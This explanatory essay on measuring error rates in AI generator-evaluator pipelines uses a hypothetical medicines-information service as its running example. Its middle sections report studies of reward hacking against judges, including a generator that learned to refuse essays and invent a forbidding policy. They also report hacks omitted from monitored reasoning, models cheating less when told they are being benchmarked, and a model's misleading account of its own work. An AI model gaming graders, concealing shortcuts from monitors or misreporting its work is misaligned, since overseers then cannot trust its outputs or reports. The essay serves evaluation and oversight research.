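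Retries also raise the error rate of the whole service. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 questions are hard and produce 80 wrong first drafts, while the other 900 produce only 20. With one draft per question, 4.3% of released answers are wrong, as before. With unlimited retries, the hard questions produce about 62 wrong answers and the others about 8, so 7.0% are wrong, even though the generator still gets 10% of its first drafts wrong and the evaluator still accepts 40% of those wrong drafts.

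The evaluator may also be worse at recognising right answers to hard questions. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluators rejected more right answers as problems got harder. Evaluators often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. In 39% of the mistaken rejections on hard problems, the evaluator's own solution contained an error. If the company's evaluator accepted only 70% of right answers to hard questions, the pipeline with unlimited retries would give wrong answers to 70% of those questions (0.32/0.46).

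These calculations assume that the evaluator's verdicts on successive drafts are independent. At the opposite extreme, the evaluator might accept every wrong draft on 40% of the hard questions and reject every wrong draft on the rest. Even with retries, the company would then release a wrong answer to 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, of hard questions, the same as with one draft, and would eventually give a right answer to the other 68%. This kind of correlation makes repeated drafting safer, although it makes repeated checks of one draft less effective.

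*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) provides some evidence on where real systems fall between these extremes. It examines a training method that has a model write several answers to each question and rewards the better ones. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems, and programs compared the final answers with an answer key. The correlation between a program's errors on two answers to the same problem was 0.530. By the formula for effective votes, eight answers therefore gave as much information about the checker's errors as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.530), or 1.70, independent answers. An operator who saw a checker accept eight drafts on the same question would have much less confirmation than eight independent checks would provide.

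The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs and between about 0.47 and 0.69 for fractions, square roots, intervals and symbolic expressions. A program that can't read one way of writing a square root is likely to misjudge every answer that uses it. Xin's checkers followed fixed rules, though, and a language model may fail differently. Xin also did not separate the effect of the answer's form from that of the problem's difficulty. Xin calculated the correlation from the programs' verdicts and the answer key, without having people mark each answer, so some of the 0.530 may reflect how often the generator was right.

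If the certificates had broken down both error rates by difficulty, the company could at least have seen the risk on hard questions. Anyone with the gate's code could then have calculated that between 4.0% and 7.0% of released answers would be wrong, depending on how strongly the verdicts are correlated. Narrowing that range requires several drafts on the same question and the evaluator's verdict on each.

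Even this would not be enough if the gate sent the evaluator's objections back to the generator. Suppose the evaluator rejects a draft because it can't confirm the stated interval between doses. The generator might remove the interval, and the evaluator might then accept the vaguer draft because it contains nothing false. A test of the generator alone would never produce that draft, since the generator wrote it in response to an objection.

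### A better generator

When a company replaces its generator with a more accurate one, the new model's mistakes may be harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues measured this with GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model solved problems and judged the solutions of all 15. The problems covered mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning about short texts, and all had known answers.

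In mathematics, the same evaluator, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The difference might be partly because both Qwen models come from the same developer, but nearly every evaluator caught a smaller share of errors as generators got stronger, in all three subjects. The researchers compared the generators only on problems where all 15 had produced at least one wrong solution, so the stronger models' errors did not come from a separate set of harder problems.

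They attribute the pattern to the way the errors look. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible slips. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case near the beginning and then reason correctly from the incomplete premise, so an evaluator that looks for inconsistencies finds none. When another model searched the solutions for surface errors, it found fewer in those by stronger generators.

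Suppose the medicines company switches to a generator that makes half as many mistakes, and its evaluator's false-accept rate rises as much as in this example.

| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Share of them that the evaluator accepts | 32% | 83% |
| Wrong answers released | 32 | 41.5 |
| Wrong share of released answers | 3.4% | 4.2% |

The generator's certificate would show a clear improvement and the evaluator's would be unchanged, but more wrong answers would reach the public. Few upgrades would affect detection this much, and in many cases the better generator would still improve the service, though the gain may be much smaller than the generator's own score implies. On one group of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions,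 the gap was 2.5 points.

Using a better evaluator may not restore the protection. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank as generators became stronger, because both evaluators missed more errors. With strong generators, filtering by either one raised accuracy by at most about 10 points. Most of these models are now old, but generators have since become far more capable along with evaluators. Detection also declined with models that reason at length before they answer.

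Testing the evaluator on the new generator's errors would have caught this, but no certificate issued before the new generator existed could include that test. The company could get some warning by testing the evaluator on errors from several generators of increasing ability. If the false-accept rate rises steadily with the generator's ability, the company should not expect its current rate to hold after the next upgrade.

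### Training the generator against its evaluator

Training the generator on the evaluator's verdicts can also change the errors it makes. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The medicines company might use its evaluator as the grader, since pharmacists are too slow to mark hundreds of thousands of drafts. Training would then favour right answers, but also wrong ones that the evaluator scores highly.

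Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied training on tasks that have no answer key. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the authority on quality and trained several smaller judges on its scores. Some judges reasoned before giving a score from 0 to 9, and others gave the score immediately. The researchers then trained small generators against each judge and used gpt-oss-120b to score the generators' answers.

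On a fixed set of 738 examples, where 100 means perfect agreement with the authority, one reasoning judge scored 89.3, and a judge that did not reason but had a scoring guide written by the authority scored 89.7. A clear difference appeared when generators were trained against the judges. Generators trained against the judge without reasoning eventually got nearly full marks from it, while the authority's scores for the same answers fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the check without doing the task. Generators trained against the reasoning judges earned high scores from both the judges and the authority.

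Without reading the answers, the researchers could have mistaken this for success. One generator, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse. Asked for 350 words on habits for success, it wrote that platform policy forbade it to write essays. It then added an end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers and consistently found the same strategy. They rewrote the authority's instructions to target the trick, but the authority still gave high scores.

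The trick also worked on a judge not used in the training. GPT-4.1 compared this generator's creative writing with that of a baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the generator scored 89.6%, higher than Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Two other generators in the study scored lower than this one on that benchmark. Content can also contain instructions aimed at the evaluator even if nobody trained the generator to produce them.

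A fixed test of the judges could not have predicted any of this, because it contained no answers from the trained generators. Running it again afterwards would have given the same scores. Testing the trained generator with a second model as judge could have appeared to confirm the result. A pharmacist marking the answers would have noticed at once that the generator no longer answered questions. A subtler strategy, such as citing plausible guidelines that don't exist, would take more careful marking to catch. When the test is run also matters, because the authority's scores rose slowly until about 700 to 1,000 training steps and then climbed quickly.

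A generator might learn reward-seeking, which is more general than a trick for one judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't isolate this tendency when the grader rewards the intended task, because seeking the grader's reward and doing the task then lead to the same behaviour.

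The method sets the grader's preference against the developer's. One copy of a model is trained on invented documents describing a grader that rewards a certain style of code and a developer who wants the opposite style. A second copy is trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

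Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, stayed small. In a test where the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor, the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, they measured a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. On one coding feature, its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

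These versions of o3 were not released products, and safety training may reduce the effect, but the experiment still gives a reason to doubt a good test result. If the medicines company's generator answers carefully in response to signs that pharmacists will mark its answers, its measured error rate may not hold when the only reader is a model with a known weakness. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the causes of such tendencies by introducing a mathematical framework that describes which training pressures make a trait more common.

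Training can also remove the evidence that an evaluator relies on. Some evaluators read the generator's reasoning as well as its answer, because a model that takes a shortcut often mentions it there. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon about what happens when training acts directly on the written reasoning. Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model.

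Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left out of its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the pressure caused it to mention them less often.

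An evaluator that looked for admitted shortcuts would have produced seemingly good results throughout that run. Its score on a fixed set of old transcripts would also have stayed the same, because most shortcuts are still mentioned in those transcripts. Only checking the solutions themselves would have shown that the reasoning had become less informative.

The problem may be shrinking in the latest models. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports on research in which the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In tentative tests, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, also found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less than earlier models. But in one environment designed to tempt it, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, and in only 7% when the prompt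 began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The figures for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, were 57% and 53%.

Fable 5.2's accounts of its own work nearly misled peralice as well. The model's explanations were so convincing that the automatic grader seemed to have wrongly marked some runs as cheating. A closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations didn't match those in the code.

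*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) shows a better way to test a generator. It builds loopholes into programming tasks so that a program can detect when a model exploits one, without a person or another model judging. The medicines company could similarly plant a false entry in a copy of its drug database that the evaluator trusts, and count how often the generator repeats the entry when its other sources contradict it. This would show whether the generator exploits that weakness, but not whether training has taught it to exploit one that the company doesn't know about. If the generator recognises the test, as Fable 5.2 may have done when told about the benchmark, the result may also understate how often it exploits the weakness when answering patients' questions.

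## Testing the pair, and knowing when the result has expired

Testing the generator, evaluator and gate together gives the most direct evidence of how many wrong answers reach the public. The medicines company could run this test in four steps.

1. It draws a random sample of questions from the service's log for the past month, including any that timed out.
2. It collects the drafts that the generator wrote for those questions at the time. Using live drafts reduces the risk that the generator recognised a test and answered more carefully.
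3. Pharmacists mark each draft right or wrong against written criteria, without seeing the evaluator's verdict.
4. The company compares the marks with what the evaluator and gate did under the prompt, sampling settings, time limits and retry rules in actual use.

The examples so far have mostly assumed that the evaluator accepts every right draft. Suppose the test shows that it rejects 10% of them.

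| | Released | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts | 810 | 90 |
| Wrong drafts | 40 | 60 |

The company should report a false-accept rate of 40%, a false-rejection rate of 10%, and a 4.7% share of wrong answers among those released (40 of 850). A single accuracy figure would be misleading. The evaluator judges 870 of the 1,000 drafts correctly (87%), but a program that accepted every draft would be correct on 90%. A single figure would also combine two kinds of mistake that are rarely equally common. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that roughly 60–65% of the mistakes by the three best judges were acceptances of wrong answers.

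Scoring rules also have to match how the gate behaves. When an evaluator rejected all of a generator's answers to a problem, Zhou and colleagues substituted the generator's unfiltered accuracy, and they counted an unreadable verdict as half an acceptance. Those conventions suit a comparison of models, but the medicines company's gate would send no answer if the evaluator rejected them all, and the test should record that result as no answer sent.

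The marking needs checking too. Suppose pharmacists mistakenly mark 1% of right drafts as wrong, which is 9 in every 1,000 drafts, and the evaluator accepts all nine. The measured false-accept rate becomes 49 out of 109, or 45%, although the true rate is 40%. A second pharmacist should re-mark all the drafts marked wrong and a random sample of the others. Automatic checkers also make marking errors. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), some faulty programs passed the tests that served as the answer key, so models that correctly rejected those programs lost marks.

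### Planted errors

The company could save the pharmacists' time by planting errors in correct answers, since it would then know where the errors were. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model inserted contradictions into research papers. People who read 50 of these contradictions judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences. Every automated review system in the study did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones.

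The tester also chooses the mix of planted errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which used 100 planted errors, acknowledges that nobody knows the mix in real empirical papers. It suggests estimating the mix by running a reviewer on real papers and scaling up the count for each type of error. If the reviewer catches 10% of some type, the estimate is ten times the number found. This can't work for a type the reviewer never catches, because there is no count to scale up.

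False alarms are also hard to count. Song scored reviewers only against the planted errors, so a genuine mistake already in the text counted as a false positive when a reviewer found it.

Natural errors from another source are not a safe substitute either. Han cites a study in which 14 open models failed to catch, on average, 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from outside.

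Planting errors is still useful for testing rare, dangerous mistakes. If the generator recommends ten times the correct dose once in 100,000 drafts, no sample of live drafts small enough to review will contain enough cases. Planting some would show whether the evaluator can catch them.

### How many drafts the test needs

To estimate a false-accept rate *f* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, the company needs about this many wrong drafts:

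*n* = 1.96² × *f*(1 − *f*) / *d*²

For a rate of 40% and a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or 369. Only one draft in ten is wrong, so the pharmacists have to mark about 3,690 drafts to find 369 wrong ones. At five minutes each, this takes about 308 hours. The 100 wrong drafts that the company already has would give a margin of nearly 10 points.

If the evaluator accepts every correct draft, the same 3,690 drafts imply that between 3.6% and 4.9% of released answers are wrong. This range accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in marking. The formula also assumes one draft per question, because an evaluator's errors on several answers to the same question tend to be correlated.

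The test requires more marking as the generator improves. If only 5% of drafts were wrong, the pharmacists would have to mark 7,380 to find 369 wrong ones.

### Two verdicts on each wrong draft

One verdict on each wrong draft gives the false-accept rate but does not show how consistent the evaluator is. Han shows that two separate verdicts on each draft are enough to measure this. If *m*₁ is the share of all verdicts that are acceptances, and *m*₂ is the share of drafts that the evaluator accepts both times, the correlation between two verdicts on the same draft is

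ρ = (*m*₂ − *m*₁²) / (*m*₁(1 − *m*₁))

The table gives the expected results for 369 wrong drafts. In the mixed case, the evaluator always accepts 30% of them and accepts each of the others one time in seven.

| | Accepted twice | Accepted once | Rejected twice | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verdicts | 59 | 177 | 133 | 0 |
| Mixed case | 116 | 63 | 190 | 0.64 |
| Same verdict every time | 148 | 0 | 221 | 1 |

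In the mixed case, the estimate would have a margin of about 0.08 either way. In Han's simulation with 4,000 wrong outputs and a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per output gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exactly 0.30. Han knew of nobody who had measured this correlation for repeated checks by a real generator and evaluator.

Two verdicts aren't enough to measure the blind spot, whose size limits what repeated checks can achieve. Suppose the evaluator has no complete blind spot, but accepts 51 of every 100 wrong drafts 79% of the time and never accepts the other 49. The false-accept rate is still 40% and the correlation is still 0.64, so the expected counts match those in the mixed case. But if the gate required five acceptances, about 15 of every 100 wrong drafts would pass, and if it required twenty, fewer than one would. In the mixed case, 30 would pass under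 either requirement.

Collecting more verdicts on each error helps only slowly to show whether the evaluator always accepts it. Han simulated one evaluator that always accepted 10% of the errors and another that accepted those same errors 97% of the time. Five verdicts on each error could barely distinguish the two, because an error with a 97% chance of acceptance passes five checks 86% of the time. Fifty verdicts did distinguish them, because such an error passes 50 checks only 22% of the time. The medicines company could feasibly collect 50 verdicts on each of 369 drafts, which would take 18,450 evaluator calls and no further work from the pharmacists. Even then, the company could not tell an error that the evaluator always accepts from one that it accepts 99.9% of the time.

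### A new generator or an edited rubric

A new generator makes different mistakes, which the evaluator may catch less often. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) used three methods to train evaluators on pairs of answers from older, weaker models. On mathematics problems, every evaluator was less accurate when it judged answers from newer, stronger models, regardless of the training method. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern in advanced mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked solutions by all three models, and each was best at catching the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. So when the medicines company replaces its generator, the measured error rate and false-accept rate both expire, and the pharmacists have to mark new drafts.

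Editing the evaluator's rubric or other instructions can change its verdicts as much as replacing the model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) told a model that scored summaries to keep the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when unsure between two. Its average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by between 0.10 and 0.23 depending on the criterion, and only 26% of its overall scores stayed the same. An edit that fixes known mistakes can cause new ones in cases the evaluator used to handle well, as Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptOps*.

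Software engineers look for such side effects with regression tests, which repeat old cases after every change. *Who judges the LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Messiaen and Berenstein, 2026) describes how the AI testing company Giskard does this for a judge that decides whether an attack on a chatbot has succeeded. People record the correct verdict for each stored conversation, and a program reruns the judge whenever its prompt or model changes. The tests use fixed, synthetic chatbot answers, so they isolate changes in the judge but do not measure how well it handles a live chatbot's errors.

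The medicines company could use its 3,690 marked drafts in the same way. If the definition of a wrong answer is unchanged, the company can rerun the evaluator on them without involving the pharmacists. If the new rubric also counts a missing warning as an error, the pharmacists must re-mark the drafts. Whoever edits the rubric should not see the drafts that will test it, because an edit that fits those drafts may not work on others.

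### A silent update to a hosted evaluator

If the company rents its evaluator, the provider may change the model without changing its name. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in hosted models that scored essays. Scoring severity changed in all five. A standard measure of agreement clearly rose in two cases and fell in two, so a newer version is not reliably stricter or better.

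The worst outcome in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) came from a minor update. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of a set of research proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% were different from those the previous version put there. The model still wrote a specific explanation for each score, so someone who read a few of them might have noticed nothing wrong.

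Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new version goes into use. It asks three questions in order:

- Do the scores still separate good items from bad? If not, the operator should not use the new version.
- Has the ranking changed by more than the evaluator's ordinary inconsistency? If so, the operator should score old items again or keep the old version.
- Has the whole scale merely moved up or down? If so, the operator can adjust for it.

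A small audit can understate the change. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 put 12.5% of 48 test proposals on opposite sides of the pass mark, but 33% of a larger set. Adjusting the scale reduced the 33% to 19%.

The company also has to notice when an update has happened. Li mixes items with fixed human scores into the evaluator's normal work. Because the items and their human scores never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the human scores and the evaluator's must come from the evaluator. But a test that is right 95% of the time will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated often enough. When Li applied a common test after every new result, it raised false alarms in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

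Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the evaluator has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each result multiplies it by a number that averages 1 if nothing has changed. An alarm sounds if the stake passes a limit, which Li set to keep the chance of a false alarm below 10% however long the monitoring lasts. In one test, the evaluator re-scored an item from a fixed set of 200 at every fifth position in the stream. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 items. With 50 fixed items and a re-score at every twentieth position, it detected the switch in only four runs. On a second dataset, the 200-item set-up detected the switch in 50 of 60 runs.

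### A new kind of user

Testing on fixed items cannot detect a change in the questions users ask. Suppose the medicines company has tested its service on questions from adults about their own medicines, and parents then begin to ask about their children, making up a fifth of all questions. On the parents' questions, 20% of drafts are wrong and the evaluator accepts 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 drafts overall, the gate now releases 56 wrong answers and 880 right ones, so 6.0% of released answers are wrong, up from 4.3%. Comparing hashes would not reveal the change either, because the model files, prompts and rubric are the same as before.

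Kleinkop and colleagues call this "judge drift". As the cases change, an unchanged evaluator agrees less with the people whose standard it should follow. They simulated this with conversations from online shopping and rewrote the evaluator's prompt as human scores came in. Rewriting could restore performance, but no method or schedule was best in every setting. They supplied a human score for every conversation immediately, whereas a live service would have few scores and would get them late. Rewriting the prompt also creates a new evaluator, which needs its own test.

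The company could record the topic of each question and compare the mix of topics with the test sample. When parents' questions exceed an agreed share, it could withhold answers to those questions until pharmacists have marked enough draft answers of that kind.

### When an old result may stand in for a new one

Companies rarely repeat every check after every change, so they need rules about which results they can reuse. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set six conditions for reusing a signed test result:

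- an authorised tester signed it
- the current policy still defines the test in the same way
- the system's intended use and setting are the same
- everything on the test's list of dependencies has the same hash as before
- the result has not passed its maximum age
- the system passed the test

A program called the planner decides which tests to repeat. Regardless of those decisions, a separate release gate checks all six conditions for every required test. The gate is fail-closed, meaning it blocks the release if any result is missing or invalid. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried nine manipulations and faults, such as a result from another deployment or one that a team had signed for its own work. The gate blocked eight. A gate that checked only for signed passes and the current policy blocked three, and one that relied on the planner's decisions blocked one.

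The ninth case got past all three gates because the definition of the groups in a fairness test had changed, but nobody had listed it as a dependency, so every recorded hash still matched. To see how common this is, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public machine-learning pipelines, all of which used a tool that repeats a step only when one of its listed dependencies changes. The tool would have avoided 83.4% of the work, but in 3.3% of changes it would have reused a result even though unlisted code or settings had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines.

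Many of these changes were harmless. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 cases and found a real unlisted dependency in 36, but the change plausibly affected the result in only 14. Evaluation steps had the highest rate of out-of-date reused results, at 4.9%, compared with 2.8% for training steps. The collection includes student and personal projects, so companies' pipelines may have a different rate.

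One case came from the public office that values homes in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024, someone corrected a line of code that had made 1 the maximum estimated value instead of the minimum. The line affected statistics on whether valuations were uniform and fair. The evaluation script was not on the dependency list, so the tool would have reused the old statistics. The office added its scripts to the list that August. The replay showed that the tool would have reused outdated results in 83 of the 264 changes before then and in none of the 141 afterwards.

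Automatically listing imported code reduced the 3.3% to 0.4% while avoiding 81.6% of the work. Rerunning a random 10% of reused steps and adding each missing dependency this exposed removed at most 22% of the problem.

The medicines company's false-accept rate depends on both models, the prompt, the rubric, the parsing rule and the drug database. It also depends on the mix of questions, which has no hash, so the company would have to define an acceptable range for the mix and add that range to the conditions for reuse.

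### Independent re-runs

A relying party may also want someone else to repeat part of the test. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers submit test results with the settings and materials needed to reproduce them. An independent evaluator then repeats 2% of submissions. The sample covers the submitting organisations at least once per cycle, and the remaining re-runs favour results close to a safety limit. If a repeated result falls outside the reported confidence interval, a governance body settles the dispute. Raza and colleagues have not yet tried the framework in practice.

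Re-running 2% of results can cover every organisation once per cycle only if organisations submit at least 50 results each on average. With fewer, the evaluator must re-run a larger share or leave some organisations out. Random selection alone is a weak deterrent, because if an organisation submits 12 false results, a 2% sample has only a 22% chance of including any of them.

Repeating a calculation on the same materials can expose invented results, but it would not show that the company chose easy questions or that its pharmacists marked badly. To check for those problems, an outside practitioner could draw new questions from the log and have other pharmacists mark the drafts. Requiring the new result to fall within the first sample's 95% confidence interval would be too strict, because both samples vary by chance. If the two samples were the same size, about one in six new results would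 fall outside that interval even if the company had reported honestly.

### What retesting costs

A company with twenty generators and twenty evaluators doesn't have to repeat the 308-hour test for all 400 pairings, because the pharmacists mark the generator's drafts and all twenty evaluators can read the same marked drafts. The pharmacists would have to mark about 74,000 drafts for the twenty generators, instead of the 1.5 million needed to test each pairing separately. The number of evaluator calls still grows with the number of pairings, but a call costs much less than having a pharmacist mark a draft.

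Most changes also need only part of the test.

| Change | New marking by pharmacists | Evaluator calls |
|---|---|---|
| New generator | About 3,690 drafts | About 3,690 |
| Edited rubric, same definition of wrong | None | About 3,690 |
| Updated evaluator | None | About 200 for a first audit, 3,690 for a new rate |
| New kind of user | Drafts for the new users' questions | The same drafts |

Risk-based sampling can reduce the marking further. Suppose a tenth of questions can be recognised as hard in advance, and they produce 80% of the wrong drafts. If the evaluator accepts about 40% of wrong drafts on both hard and easy questions, marking 740 drafts on hard questions and 1,110 on easy ones gives the same 5-point margin as marking 3,690 at random. The company must weight each group's result by its share of the generator's errors. This method fails if the company cannot tell in advance which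 questions are hard, and it may include too few drafts on easy questions to reveal a new problem with them.

Pharmacists can also mark a random sample of the answers already released. This measures what the public receives, so it can detect a change that nobody listed or noticed. But patients will already have read the wrong answers, and the sample doesn't include right answers that the gate withheld. It is also slow, because estimating a 4.3% error rate to within 1 point takes about 1,565 answers, or 78 days at 20 a day.

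The evaluator's rejection rate is a faster signal, but it can point the wrong way. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a formula for converting a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate that an imperfect judge reports:

reported rate = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × true rate

If the medicines company's evaluator rejects 60% of wrong drafts and no right ones, it rejects 6% of all drafts when 10% are wrong. If a new generator makes the same number of mistakes but the evaluator catches only 40% of them, the rejection rate falls to 4%. The service then releases 60 wrong answers per 1,000 drafts instead of 40, even though the lower rejection rate makes it seem to have improved. The company can rely on the formula only while its two measured rates remain accurate.

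Narrowing the claim requires the least testing. The company could limit the claim to adults' questions about the 50 most common drugs and to the model versions it tested, and give it an expiry date. It could also drop the evaluator from the claim and state only that about 10% of its generator's drafts are wrong. That figure would stay valid if the evaluator changed, but a pharmacy chain couldn't use it to judge how much protection the evaluator provides.
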